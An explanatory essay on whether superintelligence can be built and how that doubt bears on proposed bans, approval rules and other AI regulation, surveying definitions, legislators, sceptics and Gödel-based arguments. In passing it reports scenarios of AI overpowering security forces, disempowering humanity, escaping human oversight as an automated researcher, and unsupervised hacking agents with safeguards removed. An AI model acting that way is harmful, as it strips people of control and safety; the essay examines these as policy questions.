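# Could superintelligence be impossible, and what does that doubt mean for AI regulation?

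## What superintelligence means and the ways it could be impossible

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system, or group of systems, that far exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of thinking. Some of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described the company as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else (Kolt, *Superintelligence and Law*, 2026). Campaigners and some legislators want to ban the attempt, while other people doubt that it can succeed. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked the British government how it planned to regulate superintelligent AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that both its definition and "whether it is achievable" were still under debate (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The two debates are linked, because whether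 superintelligence is achievable depends on what would count as achieving it.

AI today consists mostly of models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, often billions. These numbers are set by training rather than written by hand. In training, a computer runs the model on examples or practice tasks, measures how far the output falls short, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model learns this way mainly from text. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Scaling means improving models by making them larger and using more compute and data, while keeping the basic method the same.

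Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of thinking tasks that a capable human can. Definitions differ on how capable that human is. OpenAI's charter, which Kolt quotes, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI would be superhuman at many things, since current models already are. Because these definitions are so loose, people disagree about whether AGI already exists. In a 2026 *Nature* article that Kolt cites, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues hold that the evidence for human-level AI is already clear. That same winter, Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that general AI had reached only the lowest of five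 levels on an earlier Google DeepMind scale, which runs from the level of an unskilled person to a system that outperforms everybody (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Both judgements predate the results of autumn 2026, such as the blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which Genewein and colleagues list among the things AI can now do.

### Better than any person, or better than any organisation

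Most writers start from the definition in philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which applied the word to any intellect that far outperforms people in practically every field they care about. The natural reading is that this compares the machine with individuals, including the best in each field. Genewein and colleagues compare it with large organisations instead. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat that group at virtually any task, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit matters because experts with unlimited access to newer tools could in principle build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and then no machine could ever pass the test.

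A system can meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without meeting Google DeepMind's. For example, a machine might prove theorems, design drugs and draft treaties far better than the best living person at each, yet do no better on the largest problems than a research field of twenty thousand people given a decade. The reverse case is hard to construct, since a system that beats twenty thousand coordinated experts at nearly everything will also beat any one of them.

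Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a group of machines that are each only at expert level might qualify through numbers, speed and coordination. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes something similar as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Kolt treats as a description of superintelligence. Whether such a group would meet the higher standard depends on how well its members cooperate. Genewein and colleagues concede that even a system that only reached expert level in every domain would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their two categories.

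The choice of definition matters for the dispute about feasibility, meaning whether superintelligence can be built at all, with resources people could obtain, within the period a policy covers. If sound, an argument that machine ability will level off somewhere between the best individual and the best large organisation would rule out superintelligence as Google DeepMind defines it, but not as Bostrom does.

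### From Turing to the Statement on Superintelligence

The idea is about as old as electronic computing. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) forecast that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person in conversation so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Turing also described a "heads in the sand" objection, the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be dreadful, and thought that people who held it needed consolation more than refutation. By 1951 Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good described how machines could come to far exceed human intelligence. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all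 the intellectual activities of any person, however clever (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that human survival depended on building one early, and expected it to use vast artificial neural circuitry.

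Nobody did, and sceptics had objected from the start. In the year of Good's article, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He argued that digital programs leave out basic forms of human information processing, including tolerance of ambiguity. The question became a matter of mass politics much later. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The one-sentence statement, quoted in full in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public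 strongly supports it. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories above 50,000. In a poll the Institute released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, though the result deserves some caution because the Institute was campaigning on the issue.

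### Four kinds of regulation

Two bills of September 2026 would prohibit developing superintelligence. Sanders and Casar announced the American one in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). In Britain the MP Alex Sobel presented the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI has published. The British government declined to back it but was exploring narrower measures on national security, as Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence quite differently from the text of the British bill, and neither definition matches Bostrom's or Google DeepMind's.

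| Definition | Whom the machine must equal or beat | By how much | Would AGI at the median human level count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | People, in nearly every field | Greatly | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Reliably, and about ten times faster | No |
| Hardin, for the Future of Life Institute | All humans, at most cognitive tasks | Any margin | No |
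| Sanders and Casar | Humans, across a broad range of tasks | A match is enough | Probably |
| ControlAI | The British government, armed forces, intelligence services and police | Enough to make them ineffective and seriously damage national security | Only if it had that power |

The American definition is broad enough to include AGI, so a person could think superintelligence impossible and still expect the bill to ban something real. A second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The British definition doesn't mention intelligence, so arguments that machines cannot truly think don't affect it. It might cover a machine whose only skill was an overwhelming ability to break into computers, but not a brilliant machine with no means of defeating the police. ControlAI's text also restricts proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for a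 target nobody can measure directly. Suppliers of AI compute would have to keep registers of their customers, and automating AI research would itself be an offence.

Approval is a weaker rule, under which a developer may train or release a powerful model only after a public authority has agreed. Sanders and Casar's bill would combine approval with prohibition by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has processes for reviewing models. The two rules can be hard to distinguish. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, says in Hardin's announcement that it is not a ban "in the usual sense" and is more like a demand for adequate safety measures.

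Rules on testing and disclosure allow development but require companies to open their models to examiners or publish what they know about the risks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models under voluntary agreements, and Lord Tarassenko wants ministers to consult on making the tests compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act do not depend on the concept of superintelligence. Kolt points out that both refer to models whose conduct would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

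Rules on use apply later still, when someone deploys a system in a hospital or bank, for example. The British government prefers these rules. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Baroness Lloyd told the Lords the vast majority of AI should be regulated "at the point of use".

People can oppose any of these rules without doubting that superintelligence is possible. Baroness Neville-Jones told the Lords that a moratorium on superintelligence would be highly desirable, but she did not expect one in the short term because the United States would not take part. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable but still asked for a consultation on regulating AGI.

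### Five things "impossible" can mean

Kolt accepts that there are "compelling reasons to challenge" the feasibility of superintelligence, and skeptics make at least five different claims. Three of these, if true, will always be true, while the other two hold only for a given budget, method or date. This difference matters a great deal to anyone drafting a law.

One claim is that superintelligence is an incoherent concept, like "the largest number", and so cannot describe any possible machine. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, develops a careful version of this argument for AGI. The paper writes the property as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, Π, *B*), meaning that whether an agent *A* is generally intelligent depends on a family of tasks *T*, how often each task comes up (*μ*), a measure of performance Π and a budget of resources *B*. Without all four, the claim that *A* is an AGI is undefined.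 Calling a system "human-level" does not specify them, because people differ widely and have no standard set of tasks or tools. Even with all four specified, a very small change in the mix of tasks can mean that a system no longer counts as an AGI, if the change brings in tasks on which its performance collapses.

Majumdar does not deny that AI systems are growing more capable, and the obvious remedy for the result is to specify the missing terms. Turing did something similar in 1950, when he dismissed "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a test. Genewein and colleagues partly do this by referring to experts, years and technology in their definition. They also use the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. That weighting is one choice of *μ*, and others are possible. For a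 law written today, incoherence is mainly a drafting problem. A court cannot apply a ban on an undefined thing, so the statute has to name tests or effects. Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly sort every possible program into AGI and not AGI, so a regulator would have to accept tests that sometimes err.

A second claim is that mathematics or logic rules out superintelligence. The best-known argument draws on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any sufficiently powerful consistent logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing's own work shows that for any digital computer there are yes-or-no questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. In response to the argument, Turing said that nobody had proved the human mind free of the same limits. Genewein and colleagues also describe a theoretical maximum of intelligence that no computer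 can reach but that increasingly powerful systems can approximate from below. A machine can fall far short of that maximum and still be far more intelligent than people. If a proof did exclude superintelligence, no one could violate a ban by building one, but people could still break the law by trying, because ControlAI's bill would punish activities designed to develop a superintelligence whether or not they succeed.

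Superintelligence might instead be impossible because of physical limits on energy, heat or the speed of signals. Genewein and colleagues agree that physical limits apply to any machine, but think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least once machines work in groups. Which definition of superintelligence is worth using in law depends on how high the limit is. If it lay just below the ability to outperform whole organisations, a law covering only machines with that ability would never apply. Less capable machines could still do great harm and would need other rules.

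Some sceptics grant all this and hold that superintelligence is possible but would take more compute, energy or money than humanity could gather. That claim needs regular revision. Genewein and colleagues estimate that chips deliver about 1.5 times more compute per dollar each year, that spending on them grows about 2.5 times, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. Together these factors multiply to 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute", the hardware total adjusted for better algorithms. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that growth may slow. Even if costs fell only fourfold a year, a computation that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. A legislature that relied on superintelligence being unaffordable would therefore want to set a date to review that judgement. It could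 also track compute as a proxy, since on this view compute is what is scarce.

The mildest claim is that superintelligence is possible, but not soon or not by current methods. Dreyfus made a claim of this kind, although he is reputed to have called AI impossible. In a 1965 report, he concluded that progress in the harder areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and named the human brain as the only existing prototype. That prediction now looks only partly right, because today's models use artificial neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain, but run them on digital computers. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, makes a similar claim today. Lord Tarassenko summarised LeCun's view for the House of Lords, saying that language is only a small part of intelligence and the real world is messy, so superintelligence is a long way off and will not come from large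 language models. If LeCun is right, lawmakers have time, but a law that restricts the training of large language models would target the wrong systems. A law based on what systems can do would still apply to whatever method replaced them.

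## The argument that regulation is pointless if superintelligence cannot be built

Doubt about feasibility can make regulation look like wasted effort. The thought rests on a short argument:

1. Nobody can build superintelligence.
2. The rule's only purpose is to prevent harm from superintelligence.
3. So the rule does nothing useful.

The argument works best against a narrow prohibition on superintelligence. It works least well against rules on how AI is used, because a hospital that relies on a bad diagnostic system harms its patients whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

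### A rule's purpose and its effects

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because a rule passed for one purpose can have other useful effects. Suppose a government that fears superintelligence requires AI companies to guard their models against theft. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, the same precautions still stop criminals from stealing a model that is good at breaking into computers. To repair the argument, a sceptic would have to replace the second premise with the claim that the rule has no useful effect except preventing harm from superintelligence. No theorem about machines can establish that claim, because it depends on what the particular rule does in practice.

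In symbols, let *p* be the probability that someone can build superintelligence in the period the rule covers, *S* the harm from superintelligence that the rule would then prevent, *O* the other harm it prevents, and *C* its costs. The rule's expected value is roughly

*pS* + *O* − *C*

In this argument, both *p* and *O* are zero, so only the costs remain. If *p* is zero but *O* is not, the rule is still worth having if *O* is larger than *C*. The formula is crude (for instance, any good that a superintelligence would have done has to count against *S*), but it separates whether *p* is zero from whether *O* is zero, which people often treat as one question.

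American policy in 2026 shows how large *O* can seem, even to a government impatient with talk of superintelligence. President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety testing on the first day of his second term, but by May 2026 the White House was turning back towards safety checks. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that an executive order then set up voluntary reviews of models before release. Such reviews have a use even if superintelligence is impossible, because officials were alarmed by the hacking ability of a model that already existed.

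A sceptic can answer that a rule aimed at superintelligence is a clumsy way to get these other benefits, and that a government worried about hacking should write a rule about hacking. This argument is better than the original, and it means that *O* should exclude any benefit that a less burdensome rule would deliver. But it still leads to regulation, though of a different kind.

### Doubt is weaker than impossibility

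The first premise is also stronger than most sceptics' view. They tend to say that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, or that it will not happen soon, and few say that nobody could ever build it.

If the premise becomes "nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible", it no longer follows that regulation is pointless. *p* is then somewhere between zero and one, so the rule might be useless or might prevent a catastrophe. To argue against regulating, a sceptic needs a further principle, such as that governments should impose no costs on an industry until someone has shown that the danger is real. Some people defend principles like this, but this one is about who bears the burden of proof, and it would apply equally to a new drug or pesticide.

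Uncertainty about AI can also be a reason to prepare. A 2026 RAND paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States keep its options open because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. That would mean spending money now on ways to see who is using large amounts of compute, on technology for verifying possible agreements, and on regulators who understand AI. However, the paper leans towards superintelligence being possible. It describes "an uncertain path to superintelligence", so the uncertainty is mostly about the route and the timing.

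The claim that superintelligence is not coming soon was prominent in Washington in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model that many people found disappointing. David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (post reproduced in full in Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He took those narratives to predict that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he observed, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were beginning to specialise. This is fair evidence that no company had begun a runaway lead by then, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence, because five companies could stay level while all approaching it. Sacks added that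 the situation "could change", and he did not argue against regulation in the post.

Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, objected that officials were using "imminent" in two senses. Their evidence against imminent AGI covered perhaps the next year, but they set policy as if AGI were decades away. This difference matters because even prominent sceptics give fairly short estimates. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, had just published a *New York Times* essay under a headline saying that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking. Yet according to Mowshowitz, Marcus's own estimate for AGI was about eight to fifteen years, and a law passed in 2025 could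 easily still be in force in 2033, at the early end of that range.

Sacks and Krishnan both favoured light regulation, but the reason Krishnan gave does not depend on superintelligence being impossible. The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, records that he welcomed an executive order aimed at overriding the states' AI rules. When he explained his views after leaving office, in Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, he argued for reducing regulatory burdens because of competition with China, whose AI he thought closer to America's than many people assume. If anything, that reason becomes more pressing the more powerful AI is likely to get.

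The administration's language was harsher by September 2026. Trump declared "I am the Hoax Buster", which Basu (2026) used as a headline. Sacks said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that ensuring safety was up to developers (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Trump still promised to look out for "BAD" and to deal with it through the existing criminal and civil courts. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, quotes that promise with approval. Lind thinks existing laws, with suitable changes, can handle AI because AI is a set of tools with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. That argument does not depend on whether or when superintelligence arrives.

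### Who holds which view

The most direct exchange on the subject took place in the magazine *Persuasion* in the summer of 2026. In June, Andrea Miotti, the founder and head of ControlAI, the group behind the text of the British bill, called for an international treaty banning superintelligence. Miotti argues that a superintelligence could overpower any country's security forces and that nobody has a method for controlling one. He also thinks governments could enforce a ban, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and satellites can see the data centres. Enforcement would get harder as chips and algorithms improved, so he wants governments to act quickly. By September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) was urging them not to wait for "another warning shot". The June essay mostly assumes that superintelligence can be built.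 It cites the companies' stated aims and the warnings of leading scientists, which are evidence that serious people are trying to build it but don't show that they can succeed.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and earned one of the first doctorates in AI, replied in July with an essay in Persuasion, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. Its subtitle, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," suggests that impossibility alone makes regulation pointless, although governments have banned technologies before anyone built them. In the essay, however, Kaplan doubts the danger of superintelligence at least as much as its possibility. He argues that intelligence is not a measurable quantity on which machines could overtake people, and that self-improvement levels off as other processes do. He adds that even if someone built a superintelligence, it would simply wait for instructions,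 because computers have no goals of their own.

Kaplan's practical objection to a ban is that no test separates a superintelligent system from current ones, or research on superintelligence from other AI research. An effective ban would therefore have to stop all related research and take today's leading models off the market. Satellite pictures would not help much either, since a large data centre might be streaming films. Kaplan instead wants independent expertise to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems, together with limits on what people may do with AI, which is still quite a lot of regulation. His proposal faces a version of his own objection, because a regulator that approves only the more powerful systems needs some way to identify them. The problem is less severe for approval than for a ban, since a badly placed threshold would delay a harmless product instead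 of outlawing it. In October, Kaplan told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the idea of AI deciding to wipe out humanity was "complete and absolute nonsense", and again said that nearer risks need public attention.

Jordan Schachtel made a similar argument that month in *American Greatness*, a conservative American magazine. *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn't Exist* (Welborn, 2026) includes an extract. Schachtel says that the people he calls doomers "believe in unproven theory", but accepts that AI must be tested and monitored, and "even restricted at times" when engineers are not confident of their controls. He does not say who should restrict it. If he means the companies, he could accept all of this and still oppose every law. He also calls existing systems "SI models" (for super intelligence), so he seems to reject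 the prospect of losing control of them, not the prospect of great ability.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, is the clearest example of someone who doubts that superintelligence is feasible but wants restraint because trying to build it can cause harm. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says of superintelligent machines that "we don't even know if they're possible", and that if they are, building them would still require many major innovations. He thinks the companies' belief in the goal makes them reckless, and he blames that belief for the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

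An AI agent is usually a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and reports the result back to the model. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport worries about agents that have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed, few or no checks on their actions, and days to run without supervision. "You don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm," he writes, and he suggests that Congress might act, though he does not propose a particular law. His account of the companies' motives is partly a guess, as he admits, but the case for restraint doesn't depend on it, because an unsupervised agent with hacking tools is dangerous whatever its makers believe.

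*Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion but takes the companies' ambitions far more seriously. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Piper worries that people will be unable to follow or check what such systems do. She wants to regulate the companies making the attempt. She and Newport could probably support some of the same rules, although she expects the attempt to go very fast and he expects it to fail.

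Believing that superintelligence is possible also doesn't commit anyone to regulating it. In Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, a writer who looks forward to humanity's "superintelligent mind children" says that opposing any ban on the research is mandatory.

| View of superintelligence | Regulate | Do not regulate, or as little as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Miotti (a treaty ban); Piper (rules for the companies attempting it) | Mindplex (no ban on research) |
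| Unknown, ill-defined or distant | Kaplan (approval and limits on use, no ban); Newport (intervention against the leading companies); Schachtel (testing and some restriction, perhaps voluntary) | Sacks (leave safety to developers); Krishnan (fewer regulatory burdens) |
| Impossible | Nobody named above | Nobody named above |

None of these people makes the pure argument, which belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. Sacks and Krishnan come closest, but they doubted that AGI was near, not that superintelligence was possible. Some people may well hold the pure argument in private or make it in passing. In the public dispute of 2025 and 2026, it seems to appear mainly as a suggestion in headlines, such as Kaplan's subtitle.

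### Scepticism as a political tool

Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can affect policy even if nobody argues that the doubt justifies the policy. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) examined this possibility years before legislators took up superintelligence. Baum calls scepticism politicised when people express it publicly for some purpose other than understanding the question better. The model is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the science linking smoking to cancer was unsettled, and hence that governments should not regulate cigarettes. An industry using this strategy only has to keep the question open, without proving that its product is safe.

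Baum identified a second motive, specific to fields with a history of grand promises. AI researchers might play down superintelligence to protect their funding, because they remember that funding falls when expectations collapse. For example, the British Science Research Council drastically cut its support for AI after a critical report in 1973.

In 2018, Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism. One example was the psychologist Steven Pinker. Baum thought Pinker's reasoning was poor but conceded that nobody had documented his motives. Pinker (2026) was still sceptical about AI catastrophe in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published in November 2026, eight years after he expressed similar doubts in his book *Enlightenment Now*, which is at least consistent with sincere belief. Baum also took no position on whether the sceptics were right, and accepted that regulation might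 do more harm than good even if superintelligence were a serious risk.

The tobacco comparison only partly fits 2026. Tobacco companies denied the danger, whereas the head of alignment science at Anthropic has publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, in a post that Newport quotes. Baum had foreseen that companies might express concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation. Kaplan suspects something similar, saying that alarm about Mythos gave Anthropic free publicity before it sold shares to the public. On the other side, the Revolving Door Project notes that Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm whose founders gave millions of dollars to a group supporting Trump. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that it is the promise of AGI that distorts policy, because companies gain an advantage in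 debates about AI's present effects by saying AGI is just over the horizon. People on every side have interests at stake, so a person's motive justifies checking their argument but does little to justify rejecting it.

### Is a ban on the impossible free?

Supporters of a ban can make the reverse of the pure argument. If nobody can build superintelligence, a law against building it forbids nothing that anyone could do, so it burdens no one and sceptics have no reason to object. This argument sets *C* to zero in the formula above.

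The argument holds only if the ban restricts superintelligence and nothing else. A law against building perpetual-motion machines would impose almost no burden, because nobody could break it. But if the law also banned research towards perpetual motion, and enforced this by requiring a licence for every flywheel, the burden would be considerable even though perpetual motion is impossible.

Proposed bans on superintelligence resemble the flywheel law. ControlAI's bill would make it an offence to automate AI research, which companies already do to some extent. Miotti would enforce a treaty by monitoring chips and data centres, so the burden on other projects would depend on how well those proxies pick out the dangerous ones. *Why a research ban?*, a companion piece to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban would also have to cover research into more efficient algorithms,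 because if people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, any ban would become much more onerous and fail sooner. Someone who found a more efficient way to train a translation system could break such a law without any interest in superintelligence. Kaplan adds that a ban would also sacrifice benefits, such as vaccines that advanced AI might have helped to design.

This reach beyond superintelligence is a problem for opponents of a ban too. A ban that affected only an impossible machine would waste legislators' time but do little other harm. To show that a ban does damage, opponents have to point to its effects on real research and real companies. Those effects may include benefits, so opponents can't safely assume that *O* is zero. For example, restricting the unsupervised agents that worry Newport might prevent some computer break-ins. He thinks companies could give up those agents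 with almost no loss of revenue, though he offers no figures, and his proposal is far narrower than a research ban.

The ban's best-known advocates defend it while accepting that it would impose burdens. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls a ban a "drop in the bucket" for governments and society, which already live with a great deal of regulation, but accepts that it would be a big deal for the AI industry. It justifies the ban by arguing that the danger from superintelligence "easily clears any reasonable bar" for state intervention. If *p* were zero, that argument would fail, and only the other harms that the ban prevented could justify its burdens.

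## Arguments that machines cannot match human thought

Hardly anyone in the political dispute says outright that superintelligence is impossible, but some philosophers and scientists have tried to prove that no machine could match human thought. Even if they are right, superintelligence could still be possible, because Bostrom defines it as superiority in practically every field, and a machine that could never match humans in one respect might still qualify. Whether each argument rules out superintelligence therefore depends on how much of human thought it places beyond machines.

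### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician's insight

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the argument from Gödel's theorem its standard form in a 1961 paper. The physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It still has supporters, and *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) counts it among the serious challenges to the view that the mind is a kind of computer.

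A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a computer could check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that for every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, some true statement of arithmetic has no proof in the system. He also showed how to construct one for a given system *F*. This statement, *G*(*F*), is about whole numbers and is true exactly when *F* contains no proof of it.

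Suppose *F* proved *G*(*F*). Checking a proof is a kind of arithmetic, so *F* could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving the negation of *G*(*F*). *F* would then be inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it contains no proof of *G*(*F*), which is exactly the condition for *G*(*F*) to be true.

Lucas applied this to machines. A digital computer follows a program, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system *F*. If someone claims that a particular machine has all of a human mathematician's ability, the mathematician can construct *G*(*F*) and see, by the reasoning above, that it is true. The machine cannot prove *G*(*F*), so the claim is false. Because the same argument works against any machine, Lucas concluded that minds are not machines.

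The reasoning shows only that *if* *F* is consistent, *G*(*F*) is true, and a machine can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To assert *G*(*F*) itself, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. But *F* is supposed to capture the mathematician's own reasoning, so Lucas's argument requires human mathematicians to be consistent and to know that they are.

Nobody has shown either thing, and there is some evidence against both. People often hold contradictory beliefs, and careful logicians have done so in their own speciality. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they led to a contradiction. Frege's confidence in them rested on the same sort of insight that Lucas's argument relies on.

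Lucas anticipated this objection. He answered that human inconsistencies are more like a machine's occasional malfunctions than like its design, since people drop a contradiction once they notice it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, including that 1 equals 2. This describes people reasonably well, but a program can also withdraw a claim when a contradiction turns up. Lucas's argument also requires knowing that no errors remain, and a habit of correcting them does not establish that. Penrose tried to avoid the problem by considering only conclusions that mathematicians regard as beyond doubt, but Frege had regarded his axioms in much the same way, and they turned out to be inconsistent.

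The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that the argument also allows that a person might be a machine without being able to tell which one. A program that captured everything a mathematician can do would be too long for anyone to read through and see that it was consistent, so nobody could see that its Gödel statement was true. Everything mathematicians have done so far is compatible with their being machines of this kind.

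Computer scientists accept Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop (the halting problem). William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, observes in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that no argument that thinking is uncomputable has gained that kind of acceptance. He adds that AI does not have to reproduce mathematical intuition if it can reach the same results by calculation. This does not directly answer Lucas, who claims that a machine cannot reach one of those results.

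Even if Gödel's theorem limits what a machine can prove, the limit may matter little in practice. A machine's Gödel statement, which the theorem shows it cannot prove, is an enormously long claim about whole numbers that nobody would otherwise have a reason to investigate. Engineers could add the statement to the machine as a new axiom, although the enlarged machine would then have a new Gödel statement. The AI behind the blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations settled a question that human mathematicians had left open, even though it ran on digital computers and was therefore subject to Gödel's theorem.

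Penrose's position also leaves more room for artificial minds than his conclusion suggests. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, reads him as proposing that human thought may be a kind of computation that no digital computer can carry out. Penrose looks for the source of this difference in physics that nobody has yet worked out. If the brain uses such physics, engineers might one day build devices that use it too.

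### Complex systems and the limits of past data

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further, arguing in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that AGI is mathematically impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), they reply to the main objections and call their thesis "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever achieve AGI, however much time or money people spend on it.

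Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so no amount of computing power will reproduce what a system does if nobody can construct an adequate model of it. They think explicit equations capture some systems but not the ones they call complex, in which the parts depend on one another, energy flows in and out, and behaviour evolves and varies with context. Human beings are complex systems, and so are the societies and natural environments they live in. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that, because mathematics can describe such systems only partly and for limited purposes, no program can do what human intelligence does.

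The formal core of the argument is the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity if the average of that quantity over one very long history equals its average across all possible histories. In symbols, for a quantity *X*(*t*) that varies with time,

lim (1/*T*) ∫ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

where the integral runs from 0 to *T*, the limit lets *T* grow without bound, and E[*X*] is the average across histories. Rolling dice is ergodic. One person who rolls a die ten thousand times gets about the same average, 3.5, as ten thousand people who roll once each. When a process is ergodic, one long record of the past is a good guide to everything the process can do. When it is not, the record may describe only the path that history happened to take.

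Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who has written about ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But someone who plays for a long time wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

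Two rounds show how both figures can be right. Players who start with $100 are equally likely to end with $225, $90, $90 or $36. The average is $110.25, yet three players in four have lost money. After a hundred rounds the average is more than $13,000, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 cents. The average is high because a few players win enormous amounts, so it is a very poor prediction of how a typical player will do.

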